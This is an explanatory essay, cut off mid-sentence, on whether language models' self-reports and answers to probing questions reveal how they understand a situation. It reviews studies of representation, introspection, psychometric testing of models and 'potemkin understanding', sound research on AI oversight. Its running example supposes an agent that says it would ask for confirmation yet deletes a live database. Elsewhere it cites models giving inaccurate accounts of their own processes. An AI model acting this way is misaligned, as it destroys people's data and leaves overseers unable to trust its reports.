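# Whether an AI model's answers about its own behaviour show that it represents situations as people do

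## What has to be true for an answer to show a shared view of a situation

A large language model is a neural network that is first trained on a very large body of writing to predict text, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many of these models now work as agents, where a program around the model lets it run commands, look at the results and act again. Since the model handles ordinary language, people who study it often ask it what it is doing, what it would do in some other case, or whether an action would harm anyone. If the answer is sensible, they tend to conclude that the model represents the situation much as a person in its place would.

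A sensible answer is not enough to show that a model shares people's view of a situation. A situation here means the facts that bear on what to do: who is involved, what is real, what the rules permit and what the consequences would be. A question-answering probe is a direct question to a model, often asked in the middle of a task, to find out how it understands the situation. A self-report is a model's statement about its own behaviour, reasons, knowledge or internal states. A model may answer a probe with a self-report ("I took this for a drill") or a statement about the world ("this is a drill").

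Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes a text. A model produces everything it writes from its activations, so finding that activations produced a particular answer adds no information. "Representation" is a narrower term for an internal state that carries information about something and that the model uses when it answers or acts.

### Four claims behind one correct answer

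Suppose an engineer tells an agent to clear old customer records out of a database. The agent has written the delete command but has not yet run it when the engineer asks whether this is the live database or a test copy. The agent answers that it is live, which is true. Someone who hears that answer might believe any of the following, in rising order of strength:

1. The answer is correct.
2. The answer depends on an internal state that tracks whether the database is live.
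3. The same state guides what the agent does to the database.
4. That state sorts situations as people's understanding of them does.

A model can answer correctly without tracking the fact it is asked about. In its training text, people who ask this question just before a deletion may mostly get a warning in reply, and the model may have learned to reply "live" for that reason. It would then have said the same about a test copy. Activations produce every answer, but in this case nothing in them would vary with whether the system was live or a test copy.

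An answer can also track the situation when that tracking had no bearing on the action. The server's name, orders-prod, was in the agent's view, but the agent wrote its command from the engineer's instruction alone. It worked out its answer from the server's name only when the question sent it back to look. If the server had held a test copy, the answer would have changed but the command would have been the same. The question therefore created the state that the engineer hoped to find. Watching what the agent does next is of limited help, because it may have good authority to delete live records, and if it stops, it may do so because the question sounded like an objection. The test is whether the action would have been different if the state had been different.

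Now let one state drive both the answer and the action, so that the agent asks for confirmation on live databases and deletes freely from test copies. It may still draw the line in the wrong place. If the state amounts to "the name contains prod", the agent will be careful with a retired production server that nobody has used in years, and careless with a test copy that the support team has started using for real customers. A person who understood why live databases matter would do the opposite in both cases. On ordinary databases the two ways of sorting agree, so no single ordinary question can tell them apart. (What should count as sorting "as people do" is a hard question in itself, since people differ and similarity comes in degrees.)

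A wrong answer does not refute the stronger claims either. A mislabelled server would also fool a careful engineer, and a model could in principle have an accurate internal representation of a situation and still give a false answer.

### When an internal state counts as a representation

Tracking and guidance both concern representation, a word that machine-learning researchers often apply to any intermediate activation. Philosophers of cognitive science use it more strictly, for states that explain a system's performance, meaning that the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented the relevant property. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding turned three conditions that many of these philosophers accept into tests for language models.

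Harding splits the network in two at some layer. The upstream part turns an input s into a list of numbers, the activation vector h(s), and the downstream part turns h(s) into an output. The property of interest is Z, whose values in the database case are "live" and "test copy". The activations represent Z if they carry information about Z, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if a particular activation vector can indicate the wrong value of Z.

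To test for information, one trains a classifier to predict Z from the activations and tries it on new inputs. The usual choice is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations (it shares only the word with a question-answering probe). The reasoning is that the information the activations h carry about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

the uncertainty about Z to begin with, less what remains after one has seen the activations. The classifier's expected loss cannot fall below H(Z | h). A low loss on new inputs therefore guarantees that the information exceeds some level. This is a weak condition. The server's name is part of the input, so any layer that preserves the input well enough will pass.

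Showing that a model uses information about a property Z requires an intervention. One alters h(s) so that successful classifiers for Z become less certain while classifiers for other properties are almost unaffected, then checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number changes these to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" and "were" in the old proportions, the intervention has damaged something else. By the same standard, an agent that loses the information about its database should waver between treating it as live and treating it as a test copy, and garbled output would not show that the agent had been using the information.

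A representation has to be capable of being wrong, because that is how it can explain failures. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes this to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, shifting the activations towards representing "waltzes" as a noun, while leaving the rest alone, should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence. Similarly, an agent that wipes a live database might have an internal state that wrongly marks the database as a test copy, or it might have no such state. The damage is the same either way, but correcting the state would have prevented it only in the first case.

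Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory and does not insist that they are necessary and sufficient. No experiment can try every classifier or hold every other property fixed, so support for a representation comes in degrees. If two properties nearly always occur together, as "live" and "has prod in its name" easily could, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

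The conditions are also relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) counts this as a fault in a general theory, because what we learn about a representation in one task then tells us little about it in others. The paper also drops the condition about error, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support robust success within a narrow domain. Its objection to task-relativity seems fair if one wants a general theory, but the relativity is useful in the database case. Answering the engineer and choosing a command are different tasks, and showing that the agent uses a state for the answer doesn't show whether it uses that state for the command.

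### Why researchers hoped to ask, and how well people do

Interventions of this kind need access to the network's internals and a lot of labour, while asking a question takes almost no effort. Self-reports also appealed to Perez and Long (2023) for other reasons. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, they wanted evidence on whether AI systems could have pain, desires or conscious experience. Theories of consciousness disagree, neural networks' computations are hard to interpret, and behaviour is a poor guide to a system that learned by imitating people. With human subjects, researchers rely on what the subjects tell them. In a survey of consciousness scientists that Perez and Long cite, the four most favoured measures of conscious perception all involved self-report.

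"Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports" (Perez and Long, 2023) treats the self-reports of the models of its time as untrustworthy. A model that writes "I am in pain" may be reproducing what people write, what human raters rewarded during training, or what its instructions tell it to say. The paper proposes training models on many questions about themselves to which the experimenters already know the answers. The hope is that the models would learn to answer from their internal states, and would also do so on questions whose answers nobody can check. The paper also proposes testing whether a model's reports agree across contexts and with those of similar models, whether they hold up against contrary evidence, and whether interpretability work finds a plausible internal cause for them. Perez and Long said they were not confident that the approach would work.

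People can also be wrong about why they act as they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson also cited a 1931 experiment by Maier, in which subjects had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When subjects were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some subjects had earlier seen a useless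 hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the real hint had helped.

Nisbett and Wilson's treatment of correct reports bears more closely on language models. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, participants read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters varied five facts, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants rated her and said how much each fact had influenced them. Observers who never saw the file read a summary of each fact and estimated how much it would influence their own ratings. For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the participants' reports correlated .94 with the real effects of the facts, but the observers' estimates correlated .98, so the participants' accuracy need not reflect self-knowledge. For ratings of how much they liked her, the participants'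 correlation was −.31, and the observers did about as badly. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, both groups were applying common theories about what influences such judgments, and they were right where those theories were right. They concluded that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some subjects may have denied an influence so as not to look foolish, and that the studies do not show that people could never report such processes accurately. A 1981 critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called their review of earlier research selective and argued that their own data do not hold up under an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues from which participants can infer what an experimenter expects. It also objected to the comparison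 with observers. This objection has some merit, because two people can reach the same answer by different routes. The match shows that subjects could have produced their reports without introspection, but not that they did.

Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's reports of their mental processes, but did not deny that people know a good deal that is private to them, such as what they are attending to, feeling and planning. A human engineer who answers "Did you think the database was live?" is reporting the content of a thought, while one who answers "Why did you stop?" is reporting a process, so the second answer deserves less trust. Even for content, a colleague's answer is reassuring mostly because we know from long experience that people who say a database is live generally slow down before deleting from it. We can't assume the same link between words and conduct in a language model.

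### A causal test for self-reports

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, pointed out a gap in Perez and Long's proposal to train models for introspection. Success might give evidence of a "mysterious" faculty, with no way to trace how an internal state led to the report. They count a self-report as introspective, in what they call a lightweight sense, if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The access need not be immediate, private or conscious.

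Comșa and Shanahan applied their test to two examples from Google's Gemini models. In one, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a short poem about elephants and then a six-step description of its creative process, from brainstorming to revision. The last step included the statement that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan allow that parts of the description might loosely fit something real. For instance, the "choice" of a rhyme scheme could correspond to a first rhyme that made later ones more likely. But they judge it far more plausible that the model was imitating how human writers talk about their work, so the description fails the test.

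The other example concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Temperature is a useful test because it has no direct human analogue that the model could imitate, and because the user sets it for each conversation, so the training data cannot contain the answer. When asked directly for its temperature, Gemini Pro 1.0 usually denied having one. When the prompt told the model that it did have one, it gave a correct estimate at a low setting and no estimate at a high one. It did better when asked to write a sentence about elephants first and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5 it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5 it wrote about stampeding hordes and "quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the sentence, and the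 model reached its answer by reasoning about that sentence. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal kind of introspection, but note that the model was not always right and that they had not set out to measure how often it was.

Anyone else could have read the sentence and made the same guess. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires a model to have better access to its own states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation. Even if we accept the lightweight test, passing it establishes no more than the second of the four claims, that an answer depends on the state it describes. A model could pass the test by estimating its temperature without using that estimate to decide anything.

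Questions asked in the middle of a task raise a further difficulty, because a model's report about an earlier turn may be a reading of the transcript. Comșa and Shanahan observe that one model can take over another's conversation and carry on as though it had been there from the start, since it needs only the text so far. They tried to reduce the problem by having Gemini write a sentence and judge it within a single response. An engineer who interrupts an agent to ask what it thought the database was when it wrote the delete command does not have this safeguard.

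## Putting the question: wording, setting and questionnaires made for people

The engineer could have asked about the database in many other ways. They could have asked the agent beforehand, in a separate conversation, what it would do if someone told it to clear records from a live system. Or they could have stopped the agent mid-task and asked it to describe the situation, to choose between "live" and "test copy", or to give the probability that the system was live. The same model can answer these questions differently, so the choice of question affects whether what it says seems to match what it does.

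### Hypothetical or mid-task, open or pointed

An investigator can ask a hypothetical question a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, without putting any records at risk. But a hypothetical question includes the important facts. "Suppose the database is live" gives the model a fact that an agent at work has to pick out from a server's name, somewhere in pages of output. An agent may say it would ask for confirmation, then delete live records without asking because it never noticed they were live. An investigator might conclude that the agent doesn't follow the policy it described, though it may do so whenever it recognises the case. The opposite error is to test conduct in an exercise that labels the database as plainly as the question did. The agent's conduct will then match its answer, and the test won't reveal its failure to notice live records when they aren't labelled.

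A mid-task question does not change the facts of the agent's situation, but it may prompt the agent to consider them for the first time. *Don't Ask*, a 2026 paper on numeric self-ratings, raises a similar worry about internal states. Few studies have compared models' ratings with an internal measure of the same state, and those that did took the measurement after the question, when the model was presumably no longer in the state of interest.

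An agent asked "Is this the live database?" can infer from the question that the distinction matters. An open request to describe the situation gives no such hint, so an agent that mentions the live records in reply gives better evidence that it was already making the distinction. Failing to mention them proves little, because people also leave out what they take for granted. It makes sense to ask the open question first, or to put the two questions to separate copies of the agent.

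### Ratings, forced choices and permission to abstain

Ratings preserve degrees, but a score of 70 has no fixed meaning. *Value Leakage* (2026) had models rate activities from 0 to 100 in several wordings. One asked how much the model would enjoy the activity and defined 50 as indifference, while another asked for its enthusiasm and defined only the two ends of the scale. A difference between ratings given under these two wordings may come from how the scale was defined. Forced choices are easier to score, but they make indifference and uncertainty look like preferences.

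Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this matters for the stated-revealed preference gap, the mismatch between the values a model endorses in the abstract and those its choices favour in concrete cases. They tested 24 models. To get stated preferences, they had each model compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, two at a time in five wordings. To get revealed preferences, they had it choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, counting each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. Each procedure ranks the 16 values. The rankings' agreement is Spearman's correlation, which for 16 values without ties is

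ρ = 1 − Σd²/680,

where d is the difference between a value's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

LLaMA-3.1-405B had a ρ of about 0.2 when both the abstract questions and the dilemmas forced a choice. When Mahajan and colleagues let models answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions only, its ρ rose to about 0.7. By the formula, the typical distance between a value's two ranks fell from nearly six places to about three and a half. When they allowed those answers in the dilemmas too, ρ dropped to around zero or below for many models. More capable models looked more consistent when only the abstract questions allowed those answers (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), but not in the other two arrangements.

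The neutral answers explain this. They made up between 48% and 100% of replies to the abstract questions, depending on the model, and Mahajan and colleagues left them out of the rankings. In the second arrangement this removed weak preferences and kept strong ones. In the third it often left too few choices to rank anything, so a correlation near zero there is poor evidence of a gap. The 0.7 describes only the comparisons in which the model gave a preference, so anyone who quotes it should also give the share that was left out. For a factual question like the engineer's, "I can't tell" may be the correct answer, and forcing a choice would make half of such answers correct by luck.

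### The same conversation or a fresh one

A model that can see its earlier answers about itself when it acts may match its behaviour to them. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, separated this effect from a lasting disposition. They gave 11 models four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of sycophancy (giving way to a user's opinion), a test of how well a model judges its own confidence, which they call honesty, and a word-association test of implicit bias. Before each task, the model answered questions about that specific behaviour, such as whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, with no instruction to be consistent. Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and correlated its answers with its behaviour, once with the questions and task in the same conversation and once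 with the task in a new one.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the first three tasks average +0.40, which is within the range for people's intentions and actions. On implicit bias, a stronger stated intention to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped answers, as Kocielnik and colleagues had expected from research on people.

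Asking models about their behaviour can change it, and the effect was clearest for sycophancy. Models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar whether they were questioned and tested in one conversation or in separate ones (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one set-up was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). Models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. Over all tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation between answers and behaviour when the conversations were separate, and Qwen 235B's fell from +0.72 to −0.14. An investigator who used only one conversation would have credited most of these models with self-knowledge, when the questions themselves had produced the match between answers and behaviour.

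Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate sessions for predicting behaviour in deployment. But a fresh conversation does not contain the situation that a mid-task question asks about. To preserve it, a researcher can copy the transcript up to the moment before the delete command, ask the question in one copy and let the model continue without it in another. This is a form of resampling, or rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript.

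A model's stated preferences can still match its behaviour when the two are measured in separate queries. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five models which they preferred among 72 possible recipients of donations, covering all 2,556 pairs five times with the order balanced. These preferences correlated .91 to .92 with rankings the models gave directly for 36 of the recipients. In separate queries, the models then advised a user where to donate, and the advice correlated .94 to .98 with their preferences. They also more often refused to advise when the pair included recipients they liked less (.57 to .83), a pattern that a format forcing an answer would not have recorded.

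The models' stated preferences predicted their advice very well but their effort hardly at all. To test effort, Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended the other way and two showed no relationship. In one of the two that did better, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. On longer tasks with tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect, though they had too few trials to rule out a small one. Advice is also the less demanding test, since recommending one of two names is close to stating a preference between them. The advice prompt also described the decision as subjective, which, as Slama and colleagues note, may have invited the models to use their own preferences.

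### Questionnaires made for people

Many investigators borrow their questions from psychology, where researchers have shown that the items belong together and that the scores predict something in people. Those findings carry over to models only if the items measure the same thing in both groups, a condition called measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that without measurement invariance, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in models, if they have it at all.

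Reversed items show how badly questionnaires made for people can fail with models. Someone who agrees with "I am outgoing" should disagree with "I am reserved", and in human samples the averages of ordinary and reversed items correlate between −.69 and −.82. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models and found correlations between +.61 and +.81. Models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. This kind of response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

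How an investigator presents the items also affects the answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work in which models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as the models received more items. In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), ChatGPT had mild to moderate anxiety scores on one questionnaire when it received the items one at a time. When it received whole questionnaires, it explicitly identified the tests, and most of its configurations scored zero. Gemini's scores were high in both formats.

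Models can also answer questionnaires much as people do, even when their answers say little about how they behave. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires on self-regulation and on the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits. Models trained to follow instructions gave more stable answers than versions without that training, and their self-reported traits correlated with each other much as people's do. But only about 24% of the associations between a trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% by chance. Telling a model to play an agreeable character sharply raised its self-reported agreeableness but hardly changed its sycophancy.

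The choice of questionnaire may explain part of this. Kocielnik and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Han's, note that even in people, broad traits only weakly predict specific acts, with correlations rarely above .20. Their own questions about specific behaviour predicted behaviour in the same conversation much better than the Big Five did. But tests on narrower subjects don't always predict behaviour. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and some correlations were negative.

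A model's anxiety score can also be stable without measuring anxiety. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, gave 12 models a 21-item anxiety questionnaire. They ran each item in all 24 orders of its four answer options, and again in a rephrased version. Six models answered consistently enough to stay in the study, and most of the six scored about as high as people. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, used first-person accounts of trauma to raise GPT-4's score from 30.8 to 67.8 on a different scale, which runs from 20 to 80. Relaxation exercises brought it down to 44.4.

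In Ben-Zion's experiment, the account of trauma came before every questionnaire item. A model that is good at continuing text would rate "I am tense" highly after a story about an ambush, whether or not anything like tension had arisen in it. Ben-Zion and colleagues call the term "state anxiety" a metaphor. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for an effect outside the questionnaire, using a test of social bias. Anxious and neutral texts both increased biased answers compared with no text, and they could not distinguish the sizes of the two increases. Texts that produced higher anxiety scores were also associated with slightly more bias. A state like anxiety could explain this small association, but the texts could also have affected the two kinds of answer separately.

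### Where the ready-made answers come from

A model's training text contains many statements that begin with "I", nearly all by people about themselves. Developers then add example dialogues in which an assistant talks about itself. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced how each source affects models' answers about consciousness. She used two families of small models whose developers had published intermediate versions, so she could give a model the same prompts at many points in its training.

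Base models, which are trained only to continue text, hardly ever wrote as an AI. Pythia-410M was trained on text collected before chatbot transcripts became widespread. When asked whether it was conscious, it continued with people discussing meditation or answering a reporter. Only 62 of its 42,500 continuations contained a first-person statement of being an AI, and Šekrst inspected all 62 and judged them accidental. The base version of OLMo 2, whose training data included text about chatbots, produced 765 such statements, but 74% of them followed a prompt that was a story about a chatbot.

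The next stage of training, on example dialogues, changed this. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in Pythia's training text and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) in a close stand-in for OLMo 2's. It occurs about 2,664 times per billion in the dialogues. After OLMo 2 was trained on them, the probability it gave to "feelings" as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have" rose from 0.0013 to 0.25.

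The finished OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but in only 15 of 25 when Šekrst demanded a one-word answer without hedging. When she told it to ignore its guidelines, it claimed consciousness in 19 of 25. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 replies, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning. The strongest influence she found was the formatting that marks a turn as the assistant's. Removing it raised the model's claims of consciousness from 8% to 32% of replies to directly worded questions.

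These models have at most 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Šekrst does not claim that large commercial models behave the same way. She also grants that an internal state may have contributed to a phrase even when its source can be traced, since people learn their words for feelings too. Still, her results suggest how an assistant trained to sound responsible could say "I would ask for confirmation first" without checking which database it is connected to. Such an answer may not be about the model in particular. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' answers about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour just as well as their answers about themselves did.

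### A protocol for a single question

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the agent takes the database to be live when it writes the delete command.

1. Copy the transcript up to the point just before the command. Put every question to a new copy, so that no answer can influence another.
2. Write five paraphrases, such as "Is this system live or a test copy?" and "Would this command delete real customers' records?" Allow "I can't tell" in each. A promise that nobody will read the answer counts as a change of wording, so test it separately.
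3. Make a reversed version of each paraphrase. Where there are options, swap their order. Where the answer is yes or no, ask about the opposite ("Would this command delete only test data?"), so that a habit of saying yes shows up as a contradiction.
4. Sample each of the ten versions 50 times at the temperature the agent normally runs at. At temperature zero, repeated samples are nearly copies of one another and reveal little about the spread.
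5. Work out the share of "live" answers for each version, counting refusals and "I can't tell" separately.

If the true share were 80% for every version, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 17 percentage points between the highest and lowest of the ten, and a gap of more than 30 points in only about one run in a hundred. A reasonable rule is therefore to stop if the gap exceeds 30 points, if the majority answer changes in any version, or if refusals and "I can't tell" together make up more than half of all replies. These limits are conventions, like those Coda-Forno and colleagues used to drop half their models, and the engineer should set them before seeing any answers. Šekrst's plain and one-word questions about consciousness drew denials in 92% and 60% of replies, a gap of 32 points, so they would fail the first test.

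If the answers fail, the engineer can report how they varied but not what the agent takes the database to be. If they pass, the engineer should ask the same questions with a matched transcript in which the server holds a test copy, because an agent that always replies "live" would also pass.

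## Checking whether correct answers come with correct use

Suppose the agent passes these checks, answering "live" however the question is worded and switching to "test copy" when the server holds one. The engineer still doesn't know whether the agent could apply the distinction to a server it hasn't seen before. With a new colleague, the engineer would ask a question or two about what makes a database live and, if the answers were sensible, let the colleague sort the other servers.

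### Why a few questions are enough for people

A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who believes that the middle line has eight will state the rule wrongly, write haikus with eight syllables in that line and reject correct ones. One mistaken belief causes all of these errors, so one question about syllables exposes it. People misunderstand haikus in only a few of the endless possible ways, so an examiner who knows these misunderstandings can choose questions that rule them out.

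Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned this into a formal condition. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string in X a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it does not. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and F_l is the set that language models might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that

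if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

By definition, a person who answers all the keystone questions correctly has the concept. This doesn't follow for a model, because the definition doesn't include F_l, the set of ways models can interpret a concept. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation matches the correct one, f\*, on every keystone question in S but differs from f\* elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were elaborate façades.

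Suppose everyone decides whether a database is live in one of three ways. Some people correctly consider whether real customers depend on it, some look for "prod" in its name, and some check whether it is switched on. Two questions are enough to tell these groups apart. People who go by the name will say that a retired, switched-off server called orders-prod is live, and people who go by whether the machine is on will say the same of a running test copy. A model might instead call every database live unless its description contains the word "retired" or "test". It would answer both questions correctly but get a copy wrong if the description said "staging", another word for a rehearsal system.

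Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone questions are valid for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do (F_l = F_h). That condition is stricter than necessary, because the questions would still work if they also detected the errors that only models make. But writing such questions requires knowing how models err, and teachers have had far longer to learn how students err.

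### Models that could define a concept but not use it

In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. Each model then did three kinds of task with the concepts it had defined correctly. It classified examples as genuine or not, generated examples under extra constraints (such as writing about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity"), and edited examples so that they did or did not fit the concept.

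| Model | Failed to classify (guessing: 50%) | Failed to generate | Failed to edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The published classification rates are twice as high, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that guessing scores 1.

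Someone who consistently misunderstands a concept, like the person who puts eight syllables in the middle line, still gives answers that agree with each other. To test whether models do too, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce five genuine and five false examples of each concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether each example was genuine. The two responses conflicted for 11% of the examples overall, 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

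GPT-4o showed both kinds of failure when it attempted a rhyme scheme. It correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and when asked about those words, it said that they didn't.

If d is the explanation and v is the verse, the correct interpretation has f\*(d) = 1 and f\*(v) = 0. GPT-4o agreed with f\* on d, which is the keystone. It treated f(v) as 1 when it offered v as an ABAB verse, and as 0 when it later rejected v. A function can't assign both values to v, so GPT-4o had no single interpretation of the scheme, right or wrong, although the formal definition of potemkin understanding assumes that a model has one. It seems more accurate to say that the model applied one standard when writing and another when judging.

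A person could give this combination of answers, although Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would. Checking a rhyme is easier than finding one, so a person who has to produce a verse on the spot may fail and know it. GPT-4o also wrote its verse from left to right without a draft. A reasoning model can try out rhymes first, which may partly explain why o3-mini contradicted itself so rarely.

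### Objections and newer results

A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition is weak evidence that even a person understands a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection in a further analysis, where they credited a model with a concept only if it both defined the concept and classified several examples correctly. This stricter requirement only modestly improved performance on ten more examples.

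The post's objection that there is no human baseline is harder to answer. Mancoridis and colleagues judged that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they did not test this. Some of the tasks would be hard even for those people. Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task in game theory, but these included building a three-by-three game with a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (ones where nobody can gain without someone else losing), sometimes with no payoff repeated. The examples of psychological biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and each label was the majority view of three psychologists. An answer that differed from the label may still have been reasonable. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 41% of these examples but only 9% of those in game theory, where the answers are clear-cut.

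People aren't always consistent either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on pairs of everyday reasoning questions that differed only in context or framing, and found similar inconsistencies in both. Where people and models are inconsistent in similar ways, F_l and F_h overlap, and a test made for people is more likely to work on models.

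Newer models still contradict themselves. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging their own valid examples and 0.67 when judging their own invalid ones. The mean of the two is 0.78, which is also what the 11% contradiction rate from 2025 converts to on this scale. The comparison is rough because the concepts differ and both sets of models include GPT-4o, but it gives no sign of overall improvement.

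Consistent answers do not guarantee correct use, though. Mancoridis and Hitzig also measured how often each model repeated mistakes that physicians had confirmed in clinical cases. The more self-consistent models repeated more of them, even after allowing for benchmark scores. A model can repeat the same wrong interpretation, and asking it to check its own work will not reveal the error.

Other work finds a clearer improvement in more capable models. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on trap versions of calculations, in which the standard method no longer applies. On traps whose original version the model could solve, the weakest of nine configurations failed 36% of the time and the strongest failed 3%. In some failures, the code didn't match the comments in the same program. For example, one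 model's comments correctly described a quantity as an average over a layer, but its code used the quantity as a flow through the surface.

The engineer's question is about a situation, and the closest evidence concerns situations that involve what other people know. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) used short stories with matched questions. For example, a shopper in a story might carry a sealed carton of spoiled milk to the till. One question would ask whether she knows that the milk is spoiled, and another whether she will pay or complain. Llama-3.1-8B identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so the model favoured the wrong answer rather than choosing at random.

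Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the 28.9% to 63.2%, so much of the gap came from the model not applying information it could supply when asked. The three models in the study had at most about 20 billion parameters, and the gap was much smaller on another set of stories. Even so, if the engineer asked about the database and then set a task in the same conversation, the question could serve as a similar reminder.

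### Accurate predictions without the mechanics

A model can predict nearly perfectly and still have learned something narrower than its predictions suggest. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry, but Newton's laws explain them through forces and apply to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's laws.

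Their method, the inductive-bias probe, examines how a trained model generalises from a small amount of new data. In the board game Othello, for instance, a sequence of moves x leads to a board φ(x). The experimenters give every board a 0 or a 1 at random, train the model briefly on 100 sequences with these labels, and see how it labels other sequences. They repeat this for many random labellings D. If m_D(x) is the model's label for x, they measure

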